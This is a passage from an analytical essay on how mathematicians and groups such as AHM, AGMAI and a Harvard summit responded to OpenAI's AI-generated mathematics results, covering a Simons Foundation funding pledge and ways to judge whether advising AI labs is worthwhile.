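AHM also made the request more central to AGMAI's position than the group had. The request came first, but AGMAI said it had written its recommendations for a world where labs were testing problems on internal models anyway. It did not mention testing in any of its three overarching principles. In one of them, it called for labs to release significant results as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with AHM's complaint about publishing so many files at once. AHM therefore also used some of the group's credibility, by citing the advice it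 agreed with and leaving out advice that favoured OpenAI.

AHM could quote the request only because the group had published it, which counts considerably in Hairer's favour. The statement didn't criticize AGMAI's members, although its appeal to stop working with OpenAI presumably applies to them.

### The money for the Simons Foundation

Neither AGMAI nor OpenAI seems to have replied directly to AHM. Actu Alt Plus said OpenAI was relying on money instead, because it was helping to finance a programme at the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science.

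The Simons Foundation (2026) announced the $15 million effort on 15 October, nine days after OpenAI promised to fund work on understanding AI-generated results. Anthropic is also a partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that the programme would pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research and that OpenAI would contribute a third of the total, which combines funding with other resources.

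AGMAI had asked for almost exactly this arrangement, in which labs pay and an existing nonprofit distributes the money. The pledge is the best evidence so far that advising OpenAI might have helped mathematicians. If each result needed six months of a postdoc's time, at $50,000, OpenAI's $5 million would cover 100 results, a little over a quarter of those in the October release. But OpenAI had spent "millions of dollars" on Navier–Stokes and other famous problems in early September, so the pledge may be no larger than what it spent on that one effort.

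Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the money to OpenAI's bad publicity. OpenAI had promised funding the day before AHM's statement, so the statement can't have prompted the promise. Earlier criticism, AGMAI's advice or both could have. Three organizations would normally need more than two weeks to agree on a programme of this size, so they may have been talking before AGMAI published anything.

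A postdoc who gets a grant will benefit whatever OpenAI's motives were. But the pledge also associates the foundation's name with OpenAI's, so people who worry about AGMAI's credibility have the same reason to worry about the foundation's.

### The Harvard summit

Two weeks after AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, the 32 participants in the Harvard summit recommended closer ties with industry. Harvard CMSA called for "sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematics community" between universities, companies and government agencies. It said departments should make it easier for staff and students to move between universities and other sectors, through flexible leave, joint appointments and internships. AHM would probably regard the intended "more porous boundary" as corporate encroachment.

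Some participants came from industry, so their support for partnerships isn't surprising. But they shared several of AHM's concerns. They wanted mathematicians to still have opportunities to contribute without using AI, and said that authors remain responsible for their claims even when these have been checked formally or by AI.

They also did some of the organizing that Buzzi had recommended. They proposed that departments give less weight to the first proof of a result when an AI tool can produce one with little effort, and instead give credit for work such as turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. A hiring committee can do both without consulting an AI lab. Evidently AGMAI's decision to advise OpenAI had not stopped other mathematicians from working to change their own institutions.

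A partnership could give mathematicians more influence than AGMAI has, because a department that shares staff with a lab and sends it interns can threaten to end an arrangement the lab finds useful. But interns who hope for a job at the lab and professors with joint appointments have a reason not to criticize it, so a partnership carries more risk of ordinary bias than unpaid advice does. It is also unclear what "guided by the mathematics community" would mean if the lab and the mathematicians disagreed.

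### What would favour each side

Hairer expected that the labs would ignore some of the advice and that some mathematicians would be angry, so neither event shows that he was wrong to join.

| What to look at | Would favour advising | Would favour refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is costly to follow | A lab gives up something it wanted to do | Labs follow only cheap advice |
| Announcements that name AGMAI | Labs list the advice they rejected | Labs mention only that they consulted the group |
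| AGMAI's response when a lab rejects its advice | Members object publicly | Members stay silent while the lab uses their name |
| Labs that mathematicians refuse to help | They carry on as before | They change their conduct to win mathematicians back |

AGMAI could itself influence the announcements by asking any lab that mentions its advice to list the recommendations the lab rejected and give reasons. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have similarly had to either follow a code of good governance or explain why they haven't. A lab could do this in a paragraph, and readers would learn about the disagreement without having to find AGMAI's website.

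Researchers could also directly measure how much credibility OpenAI gains from the group's name by giving 1,500 people the company's October announcement in three versions and asking how responsibly it had behaved. The first version would leave out AGMAI, the second would say that OpenAI had consulted the group, and the third would add that the group had asked OpenAI to stop testing and that the company had declined. If the second version were rated much higher than the other two, OpenAI would be gaining credibility mainly because readers didn't know about the disagreement. If all three got similar ratings, AHM would have less reason to worry about lending OpenAI legitimacy.

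The members can also resign. This would embarrass OpenAI only if the company benefits from their names, so the credibility that worries AHM is also the group's main source of pressure on the company. They could threaten to resign to press OpenAI to accept a recommendation it would otherwise reject. But they can resign only once, and they would probably then lose any access they had to the company's plans. Hairer did not say what would make him leave.
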